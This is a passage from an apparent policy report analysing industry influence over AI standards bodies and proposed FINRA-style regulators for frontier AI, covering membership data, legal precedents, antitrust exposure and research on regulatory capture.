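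This may be partly why JTC 21 has struggled to agree on some subjects. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that agreement was especially hard to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The American drafts involve value choices too. NIST's documentation draft sets no limit on risk, but it lets developers leave out their test results, which is a choice about what the public is entitled to know, whether or not a company asked for it.

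The European Commission considers it reasonable that companies play a central part, since standards need industry expertise and companies are their main users. It also disputes the critics' figures on how many of JTC 21's experts come from industry. More importantly, it says it will check each finished standard against the AI Act before the standard gains legal effect.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission's review would be meaningful,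 though she urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her finding on the Commission's supervision does not settle whether companies dominate the drafting.

### When rivalry protects the public

AI companies compete fiercely and often want different things from a standard, so industry is not the single actor that the critics' case can suggest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that a government regulator would face pressure from many other interests, such as lawyers, media companies and universities whose work AI threatens. Moving standard-setting from a consortium to a regulator would therefore not free it from special interests.

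Rivalry protects the public when a flaw in the standard would help one company at another's expense. If a developer proposes a benchmark on which its own model does suspiciously well, its competitors have the skill to find out why and a good reason to tell the committee. Business customers can play a similar role, since a bank that will be held responsible for a model's mistakes wants its supplier to disclose known faults. JPMorgan Chase belongs to the NIST consortium alongside the developers.

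Rivalry between developers gives much less protection when a strict rule would cost all of them money and the benefits would go to outsiders. Ten developers may compete for customers, but all ten would save trouble if none had to publish its failed tests. Each can object for its own reasons, without conspiring. Companies also find it easiest to speak with a single voice on these issues, and Büthe and Mattli found that doing so is very effective.

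Large developers might also share an interest in a standard that requires expensive paperwork their smaller competitors cannot afford, even if it does little for safety. An agency can therefore rely on rival companies to do much of the work of checking a benchmark, but it needs people from outside the industry when the committee decides how much risk to allow or whether developers must publish their results.

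## The case for putting legal authority behind the standards

Even if a consortium attracts the right experts and keeps its largest members in check, a developer in a hurry can ignore the standard it publishes. Some people would therefore separate drafting from enforcement, letting companies and researchers write the tests but giving somebody the power to make developers take them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary White House pact of September 2026 will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

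The argument holds even if every developer takes safety seriously. Suppose two rivals both believe in a 30-day outside review, but a month's head start would shift $300 million in sales from one to the other. Neither loses sales if both wait, but a company that waits alone loses $300 million. Unless each can rely on the other to wait, both may skip a review that both would have accepted. A legal requirement solves this problem by binding both companies, which a voluntary guideline cannot do, however good its tests are.

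The US government has already stepped in without such a rule. In the summer of 2026 it twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who should make such a decision, what evidence should trigger it or how the public would know it was justified. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* also criticizes the lack of a plan in its title. With a law, companies would at least know in advance what could get a model stopped.

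### How FINRA works

Most of the American proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' existing regulator merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange, and it oversees more than 3,000 firms. Its powers come from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which also sets out how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

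A firm that trades securities for the public must register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join an SEC-registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. Members fund FINRA through annual fees that rise with their revenue and number of brokers, and through a charge on trades.

FINRA writes its own rules but needs the SEC's approval for important ones. Its staff draft the rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes the proposal for comment before deciding. Routine changes, including most fee increases, can take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules, or delete parts of them, on its own initiative.

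Discipline follows a similar pattern. If FINRA's enforcement staff believe a firm has cheated its customers, they file a complaint with a panel, usually a hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board includes people from member firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that this protection can weaken through "composition drift", as the outside governors acquire conflicts of interest.

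*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the firms that fund it ahead of investors. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, but SLCG used public records to identify at least 13 that it thought should have received it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

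A hypothetical example illustrates Bennett's point. If compliance costs a firm $20 million a year, and a firm that doesn't comply has a 40% chance each year of being caught and fined $5 million, breaking the rule costs $2 million a year on average. The fine would have to exceed $50 million before compliance became cheaper. Legal authority does little if the people who hold it set penalties this low, and a regulator whose budget and board come partly from the industry may be reluctant to raise them.

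Even so, FINRA has powers that no AI body has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management among its members, includes every major American lab except xAI, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. But it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) lists precedents for an AI regulator without making this distinction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which is on the list, writes standards that power companies must follow once a federal commission approves them. The American Medical Association, also listed, is a society that doctors can decline to join, and state boards decide who may practise medicine.

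### Three designs for frontier AI

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. The idea gained support on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for a US standards body modelled on FINRA. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the SEC.

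Under Hassabis's design, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. It would then test these models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would at first develop the tests in consultation with the labs, but later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

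Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a different proposal on 10 June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground a plane. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, so Anthropic had asked only for transparency. He thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had since settled the question. His argument responds directly to the view that governments should wait for the science to mature, but it is much stronger for hacking, where the danger has appeared, than for loss of control, where he says only that serious risks "may not be far behind".

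Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes applying the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would address Bennett's complaint about FINRA.

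The third design comes from the companies acting together. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

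The companies first wanted a federally supervised body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report.

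| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal regulator | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Not specified for the regulator; developers would engage evaluators | Not announced |
| Who writes the rules | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | Congress sets the duties; government and industry set standards for evaluators | The Authority |
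| Access to models | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release; compulsory later | Compulsory testing by a qualified third party | Undecided, as is whether it would run tests itself |
| Power to block a release | None at first; later a model would have to pass before US release | Yes, for four kinds of catastrophic risk | None announced |
| Government oversight | Federal supervision | Government makes the final decision, with safeguards against political favouritism | None planned |

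Hassabis's and Amodei's proposals are more alike than the comparisons they chose suggest. Hassabis wants his review to become compulsory, and Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. Axios describes Amodei's regulator as having the power to block a model from the first day, but Anthropic's summary allows for a lighter approach at the start. The proposals differ most on who would refuse a release, which Hassabis would leave to an industry-funded body with a federal supervisor and Amodei to the government.

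Hassabis's voluntary phase has two gaps. He wrote that labs would submit models "up to 30 days" before release, so a lab could comply by handing over its model a week before launch. Kahn describes the period as "at least 30 days". Hassabis also set no date for making review compulsory. That would happen once the tests had proved "effective and robust", but he did not say who would judge this. If the labs had a say, they could keep the system voluntary by continuing to find fault with the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, told reporters he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

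Google's own version, which it calls a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), is milder still in the near term. Before releasing a substantially new model, a lab would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check this once a year and report confidentially to the FARO. A lab could therefore pass by following a lax framework. In its white paper, Google expects audits against common standards to come later. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits voluntary.

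OpenAI's proposed evaluator also could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which adds that most of the institutions the plan needs do not exist yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to advanced models as leverage.

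The Standards Authority is the least developed of these schemes. It would support tests before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, decide what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify outside auditors. Some members of the working group want it to add to the testing already done by CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre, because they doubt that CAISI has the resources. The group had not agreed on how to divide the work or chosen a leader, though the names under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser.

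In September the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they apparently had not done so by early December. Government oversight could still return, since the new federal AI task force can let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. Without government oversight, the Authority would depend on each company's willingness to accept an unwelcome result. The example of the two rivals suggests that companies would be least willing to do so just before an important release.

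### Meta's objections

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five companies and found that only Meta opposed outside review before release altogether. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead in AI. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that he also advised President Trump against an industry standards body. According to 李, the draft executive order collapsed because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it.

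How much a review would delay a model depends on when the review happens. If a lab releases a model every 90 days and can start a 30-day review only after finishing all its own preparations, the review takes up a third of the cycle. If the reviewers work while the lab is still running its own safety tests, the delay could be close to zero. Hassabis's proposal allows either arrangement, so Zuckerberg's worry about a badly run review is reasonable, but his case against having any review is weaker.

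Zuckerberg instead proposes that companies give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff. Officials would get an earlier warning than under the other plans. But later training can add abilities, and the safeguards that matter to the public may not exist yet, so officials could infer little from a clean result on the early version about the model that people eventually use. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in Meta's plan.

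Meta may be able to stay out of the Standards Authority at first. 李 reports that the founders did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most open-source model developers, though a model that reached the thresholds could come under the standards later. If Meta released a frontier model in the meantime, members that had submitted to review would face the competitive pressure that a compulsory system is supposed to remove.

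### Five problems for any regulator

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work, but they think its success depends on decisions that the current proposals leave open. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. They set out five problems, which apply well beyond the FINRA model.

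*Independence.* Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Even without bribery, a strict evaluator loses customers to a lenient one if developers can choose their evaluators. Amodei's plan has the same weakness wherever developers hire private evaluators. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic's full framework addresses this partly by assigning evaluators to developers at random, so that leniency would no longer bring in more work.

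*National security.* An AI evaluator might discover something that an enemy could use as a weapon, which FINRA's inspectors normally do not. It would also be an obvious target for spies because it would have early access to every leading lab's models. Too much secrecy would turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies that outsiders could not check, but if those agencies were too little involved, dangerous abilities could go untested until an adversary found them.

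Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the verdict of an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust that body either if it tests for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A US sales ban would have some influence abroad, because foreign developers want American customers, but Kahn points out that it would not affect a model that another government built for its own military.

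Labs now let evaluators in at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that depends on the labs for access has a reason to soften its criticism. It also needs people who can test the most advanced models, and most of them work for the labs. CAISI's recent history shows how hard it is to avoid this reliance on industry by excluding anyone with ties to it. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned after about three months.

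Researchers have not settled how to assess frontier models. Benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the top, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can be out of date soon after a model changes. Making a test compulsory does not make it accurate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the regulator to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score. They also want the regulator to say openly that its early findings are provisional. This is sensible, but a company can follow every required step and still sell a harmful product, a problem that critics of European standards also describe.

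Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy for the conflict of interest is to separate three jobs that FINRA combines. One organisation would write the specifications defining what counts as safe and what counts as tested, and AI companies would not fund this work. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through the benchmarking group MLCommons, because every evaluator would use the same tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining national security expertise from an organisation like RAND with civil rights expertise from one like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

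Under the proposal, companies would also promise money and access to models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. Government analysts with security clearance could suggest threats to test for but would not write the tests. The evaluators would publish general ratings, give each lab its own detailed results in confidence, and classify only the most dangerous findings. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

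The ban on company money is the boldest part of the plan and the hardest to define. Taken literally, it would cover the salary of an engineer whom a company sends to a drafting committee. The NIST consortium would then violate the ban because its members contribute paid staff time to the task groups, even though NIST staff write the drafts on public salaries. If the ban covered only direct grants, companies could keep most of their influence by supplying the experts and the data. A workable version would probably let company staff give evidence and comment on drafts, but leave decisions about the text and thresholds to people with no financial ties to the industry.

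Somebody else would then have to pay. Congress could, but an agency that depends on annual appropriations is exposed to political pressure, as CAISI's turnover suggests. Charitable foundations could help, though one whose wealth consisted of shares in an AI company would hardly be neutral. The plan would remove a known conflict of interest, but it would be an improvement only if it secured reliable funding.

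### Can the government hand this power to a private body?

Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), a summary of a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, gives a fair account of both sides. Governments have little AI expertise and regulate slowly, which is a serious reason to delegate power to private experts. But Frazier argues that supporters of self-regulation may not fully acknowledge its repeated failures and the constitutional obstacles it faces.

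The constitutional problem goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The court objected to giving some businesses power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Private bodies may therefore help regulate, provided a public authority stays in charge.

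A recent dispute about horse racing shows how closely courts can examine that condition. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the job of writing the sport's safety rules under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court held this unconstitutional in November 2022 because the commission could reject rules that conflicted with the law but could not change them. Congress gave the commission that power the following month. Google's white paper describes the supervising agency as having an "ultimate veto" over its members' rules. The horse-racing case suggests that Congress should also let the agency rewrite them.

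FINRA has faced a similar challenge. In 2023 it tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that Alpine would probably win its argument that expulsion without prior review gave a private body too much power. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for Alpine to request a review had passed. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA's proceedings continue.

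This matters a great deal for the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan. Suppose the standards body finds on the last day of its review that a model can help people attack power grids. If the body's refusal has no force until a federal agency has examined it, the lab could release the model in the meantime. A court might see the loss of one product as less serious than expulsion from an industry. Congress could also avoid the problem by letting the agency impose a short hold while it reviewed the finding. But the agency would need enough technical staff to understand the evidence, and supporters of a private body say the government lacks that expertise.

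Amodei's design carries less of this risk because the government would make the decision itself, "in light of" an outside assessment. The problem would return if officials had to accept a private evaluator's conclusions. The Standards Authority avoids the problem entirely because it would have no public power to misuse.

Any compulsory scheme would probably also need an act of Congress. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself require private labs to join a regulator and pay its fees. The SEC has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but its powers concern securities. Kahn writes that it is the only federal agency with such authority, which is too sweeping because the electricity regulator has a similar role. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) prefer legislation because many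 Americans do not trust AI and, they argue, only Congress can restore that trust.

### Antitrust

A standards body without government backing is more exposed to competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against the harm to competition. They are much less tolerant of agreements between competitors to produce less, and they could see an agreement to release models more slowly that way.

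On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

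The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to something. Rival executives can call for the same policy in public without making a deal, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. A standards body would make an agreement easier to prove, because it would have members, minutes and written commitments. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. That might be lawful under federal supervision, but if the Standards Authority did so on its own, future plaintiffs would have much better evidence than a set of public statements.

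In two Supreme Court cases, government supervision affected whether the New York Stock Exchange was liable under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas broker without giving him a hearing or an explanation. The court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, which looked like price-fixing, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. A government-supervised AI regulator might receive similar protection if the law creating it were clear enough.

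Standards bodies do not get this protection merely because governments rely on their work. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit who feared competition from plastic recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in a model electrical code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could not claim immunity, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code.

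The 2004 act on standards organisations would give the Standards Authority limited help. If a body's procedures meet the act's definition, courts cannot automatically find its conduct illegal under antitrust law or award triple damages against it. The act does not change the rules for the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could face a claim if they wrote a test that kept a rival's model off the market, even if the Authority had followed good procedures.

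### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He does not object to regulation, but he wrote of the guardrails that "the dispute is over who writes them", and he wants to know whose interests they will protect. According to 李, others in the industry worry that the Standards Authority will create a new barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

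The large labs already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification would require. A $10 million annual review would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.02% at one with $50 billion. A delay could also do more damage to a young company with one product than to Google, which has income from other businesses.

Both Hassabis and Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which answers much of this charge. But a challenger would still have to take on the costs of regulation just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders. By then, its models may well be dangerous enough to need testing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an exemption for newcomers would have excused it from testing.

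Whoever sets the threshold can therefore decide which competitors face the rules. Anthropic would write its figures into law. Google would start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's limit, and then replace this with a measure of what a model can do, since computing power is a poor guide to danger. Google's reasoning is sound, but a test of ability needs regular updating, and Hassabis would leave the choice of benchmarks to the standards body. If the leading labs dominated its board, they could change the threshold to subject a rival to review or exempt one of their own models. A supervising agency would have to approve each change, for the same reason the SEC approves FINRA's rules, after hearing from companies like Cohere.

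## Does a broad membership lead to balanced standards?

A supervising agency checks a standards body's decisions after the body has made them. Governments can also try to prevent unfair decisions by putting people with opposing interests on the committee from the start. The NIST consortium follows this multistakeholder approach, but a varied membership does not guarantee that smaller members influence the text.

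### Four measures of influence

Researchers can measure a group's influence on a standard by counting its seats, the drafts it wrote, its accepted comments or its changes to the text.

Counting seats is the easiest way to measure balance, but many members do little. National AI standards committees in Europe can have more than a hundred listed members. An officer on one of them told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If all five work for companies, having many universities as members does little to balance the standards.

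Authorship shows influence over a standard more directly than membership does, since whoever writes the first draft chooses its structure and most of its wording. But an editor sometimes only records what the committee has already agreed, and an independent author may depend on a company's data.

Counting accepted comments gives small corrections the same weight as major ones. Suppose a company submits 100 comments and the committee accepts 80, all of them corrections to terms and cross-references. A charity submits five, and the committee accepts one, which makes a safety test compulsory. The company's success rate is 80% and the charity's is 20%, but the charity has changed the standard more. Official replies to comments can also mislead. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies'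 references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Comparing successive drafts of a standard shows what changed but not who caused the change, because a company, a university and a ministry may all have asked for it. The comparison also misses the influence of anyone who was happy with the first draft.

### Who belongs to the NIST consortium

Companies make up just over half of the NIST consortium. NIST (2024) published its first member list in February 2024, and the latest version dates from 20 October 2026. The table below counts each entry once, so a university with two research centres on the list counts twice. It classes law firms, consultancies and health insurers as companies, and non-profits that represent companies as industry associations.

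| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 119 (53%) | 99 (52%) |
| Industry associations | 14 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| Universities and their research centres | 38 (17%) | 44 (23%) |
| Other non-profits | 50 (22%) | 31 (16%) |
| Public bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 224 | 190 |

Companies and their associations together held about 59% of the entries on both dates. The rest of the membership shifted from non-profits to universities. Data & Society and the Leadership Conference Education Fund, which had joined to bring social effects and civil rights into the work, are no longer listed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which was the only trade union body, are also no longer listed, and neither are Hugging Face, Databricks and Visa. Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum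 have joined since 2024.

The 31 remaining non-profits are a mixed group. RAND, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses do research for the government, while METR and Redwood Research study the risks of advanced AI. Only a handful, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, exist mainly to speak for consumers or particular communities. The 99 companies are just as varied and include banks and a tractor maker, which buy AI systems and may want stricter rules for their suppliers.

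Much less is public about who does the work. NIST's July 2026 FAQs describe the subjects of the six task groups but do not name their leaders or members, so the non-profits could be spread evenly across the groups or concentrated in one. NIST could probably clarify this quickly, because every member's agreement must name the people who take part.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The European committee JTC 21 had no public list of participants when Corporate Europe Observatory studied it. The code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC, the committee's parent bodies, forbids participants to reveal who else attends or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles or whom others described as taking part. It added a few more from other online sources, such as conference biographies.

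This produced 143 names. Corporations employed 54 of them (38%) and consultancies another 24 (17%), which together make up the group's headline figure of 55% for industry. Another 23 people (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as part of it. Counting them is reasonable because companies can hire them, but consultants do not have to say publicly whose interests they represent.

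Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to show that large technology companies write the rules for their own products, as the title of its press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), suggests. It acknowledged that its list of members was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership, but saw no reason to suspect a bias. The list is probably somewhat biased, because consultants have more to gain than union officials from advertising standards work on LinkedIn.

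The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57, and industry's share would be 39% if none of the 57 came from industry and about 68% if all of them did. The study alone therefore cannot establish a majority, but the Commission accepted in its written reply that industry had one. The European Commission (2025) also said that several of its officials were following the committee's discussions to keep the standards in line with the AI Act.

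Companies were also well represented in the national committees, whose delegations vote on JTC 21's standards. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 people on the AI committee came from industry. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although they had to present the position their national committee had agreed.

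The study also found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were very similar to existing international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify editors for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. This is better evidence of influence than the seat count, though the sample is small and a company's employee can still edit a text fairly.

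### The EU's Code of Practice

For general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, the EU instead asked independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how developers could meet their duties under the AI Act. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited developers, companies that build on their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics to take part. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission.

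Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. All participants could join working groups and send written comments, but the developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these workshops by calling the developers the "main addressees" of the Code.

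The timing of the workshops may have helped the developers. After the second draft, the working groups met between 13 and 17 January 2025, and the workshops for developers and national governments followed in the weeks of 20 and 27 January, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The developers could therefore respond to points others had raised in the working groups, while a charity had no later meeting in that round at which to reply. For the next round, the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

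Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the developers would do most of the work on the Code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, its later report with the lobbying watchdog LobbyControl, argued that the developers had used their access to weaken the rules. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes". But the feedback came from a survey, the working groups and the developers' workshops, so it is hard to tell whose comments caused which change.

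The third draft disappointed civil society by making it optional for developers of the most powerful models to consider the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which they previously had to assess. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires those developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which risks to assess.

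In the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of those members, said that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions". Benifei had an obvious reason to claim credit, but none to exaggerate what the companies had won. The members' leverage came from their role in the legislature, which an ordinary charity in a working group did not have.

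Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the act. The signatures do not show whether the text was balanced, because a company might sign a strict code to reassure regulators or a weak one because complying takes no effort. Records of who took part would help, and Mateus Carvalho filed a request with the Commission for the names of the civil society groups that participated and details of what they contributed.

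### What experts mean by capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues study how AI companies try to influence US policy. They count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused the harm, so a membership list cannot prove capture.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Only one expert mentioned deliberate obstruction, giving AI standards bodies as the example.

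Most of the experts were more worried about weak regulation than about rules designed to keep out competitors. But most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warned against drawing that conclusion. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

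The interviews help identify which tactics to look for. Nobody in the sample worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through personal referrals. The counts therefore measure how common each worry was among these experts, not how often a tactic succeeds. The most common worry was agenda-setting, which a count of seats or accepted comments would largely miss.

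### How commercial stakes slow a committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is about as open as a standards body can be. The legal guide *Governance, Process, And Getting Things Done* explains that the IETF has no formal membership and that anyone can take part as an individual. But as the internet became commercial, the private sector's share of participants grew from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

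The economist Timothy Simcoe suspected that this had made agreement harder. A company whose preferred technology becomes the standard can save the cost of redesigning its products or earn money from its patents, so it has a reason to hold out for that technology. His paper *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked the IETF's slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts of this kind.

*Standard Setting Committees*, an earlier manuscript by Simcoe (2010), describes the method in detail. For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations. He then compared the IETF's standards, which it endorses, with its informational and experimental papers, which it does not. Both go through the same publication process, but companies have little reason to fight over a paper without an endorsement. If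 commercial participation delayed only the standards, conflict was a more likely cause of the delay than a slow chair or a difficult technology.

Simcoe found this pattern, with each extra percentage point of private-sector participation adding about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other papers. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days. The average standard took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 with another method. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is consistent.

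Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer. Simcoe suggested that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but a university researcher who cares about a single proposal has little to trade. This result is weaker, because the difference fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same working group.

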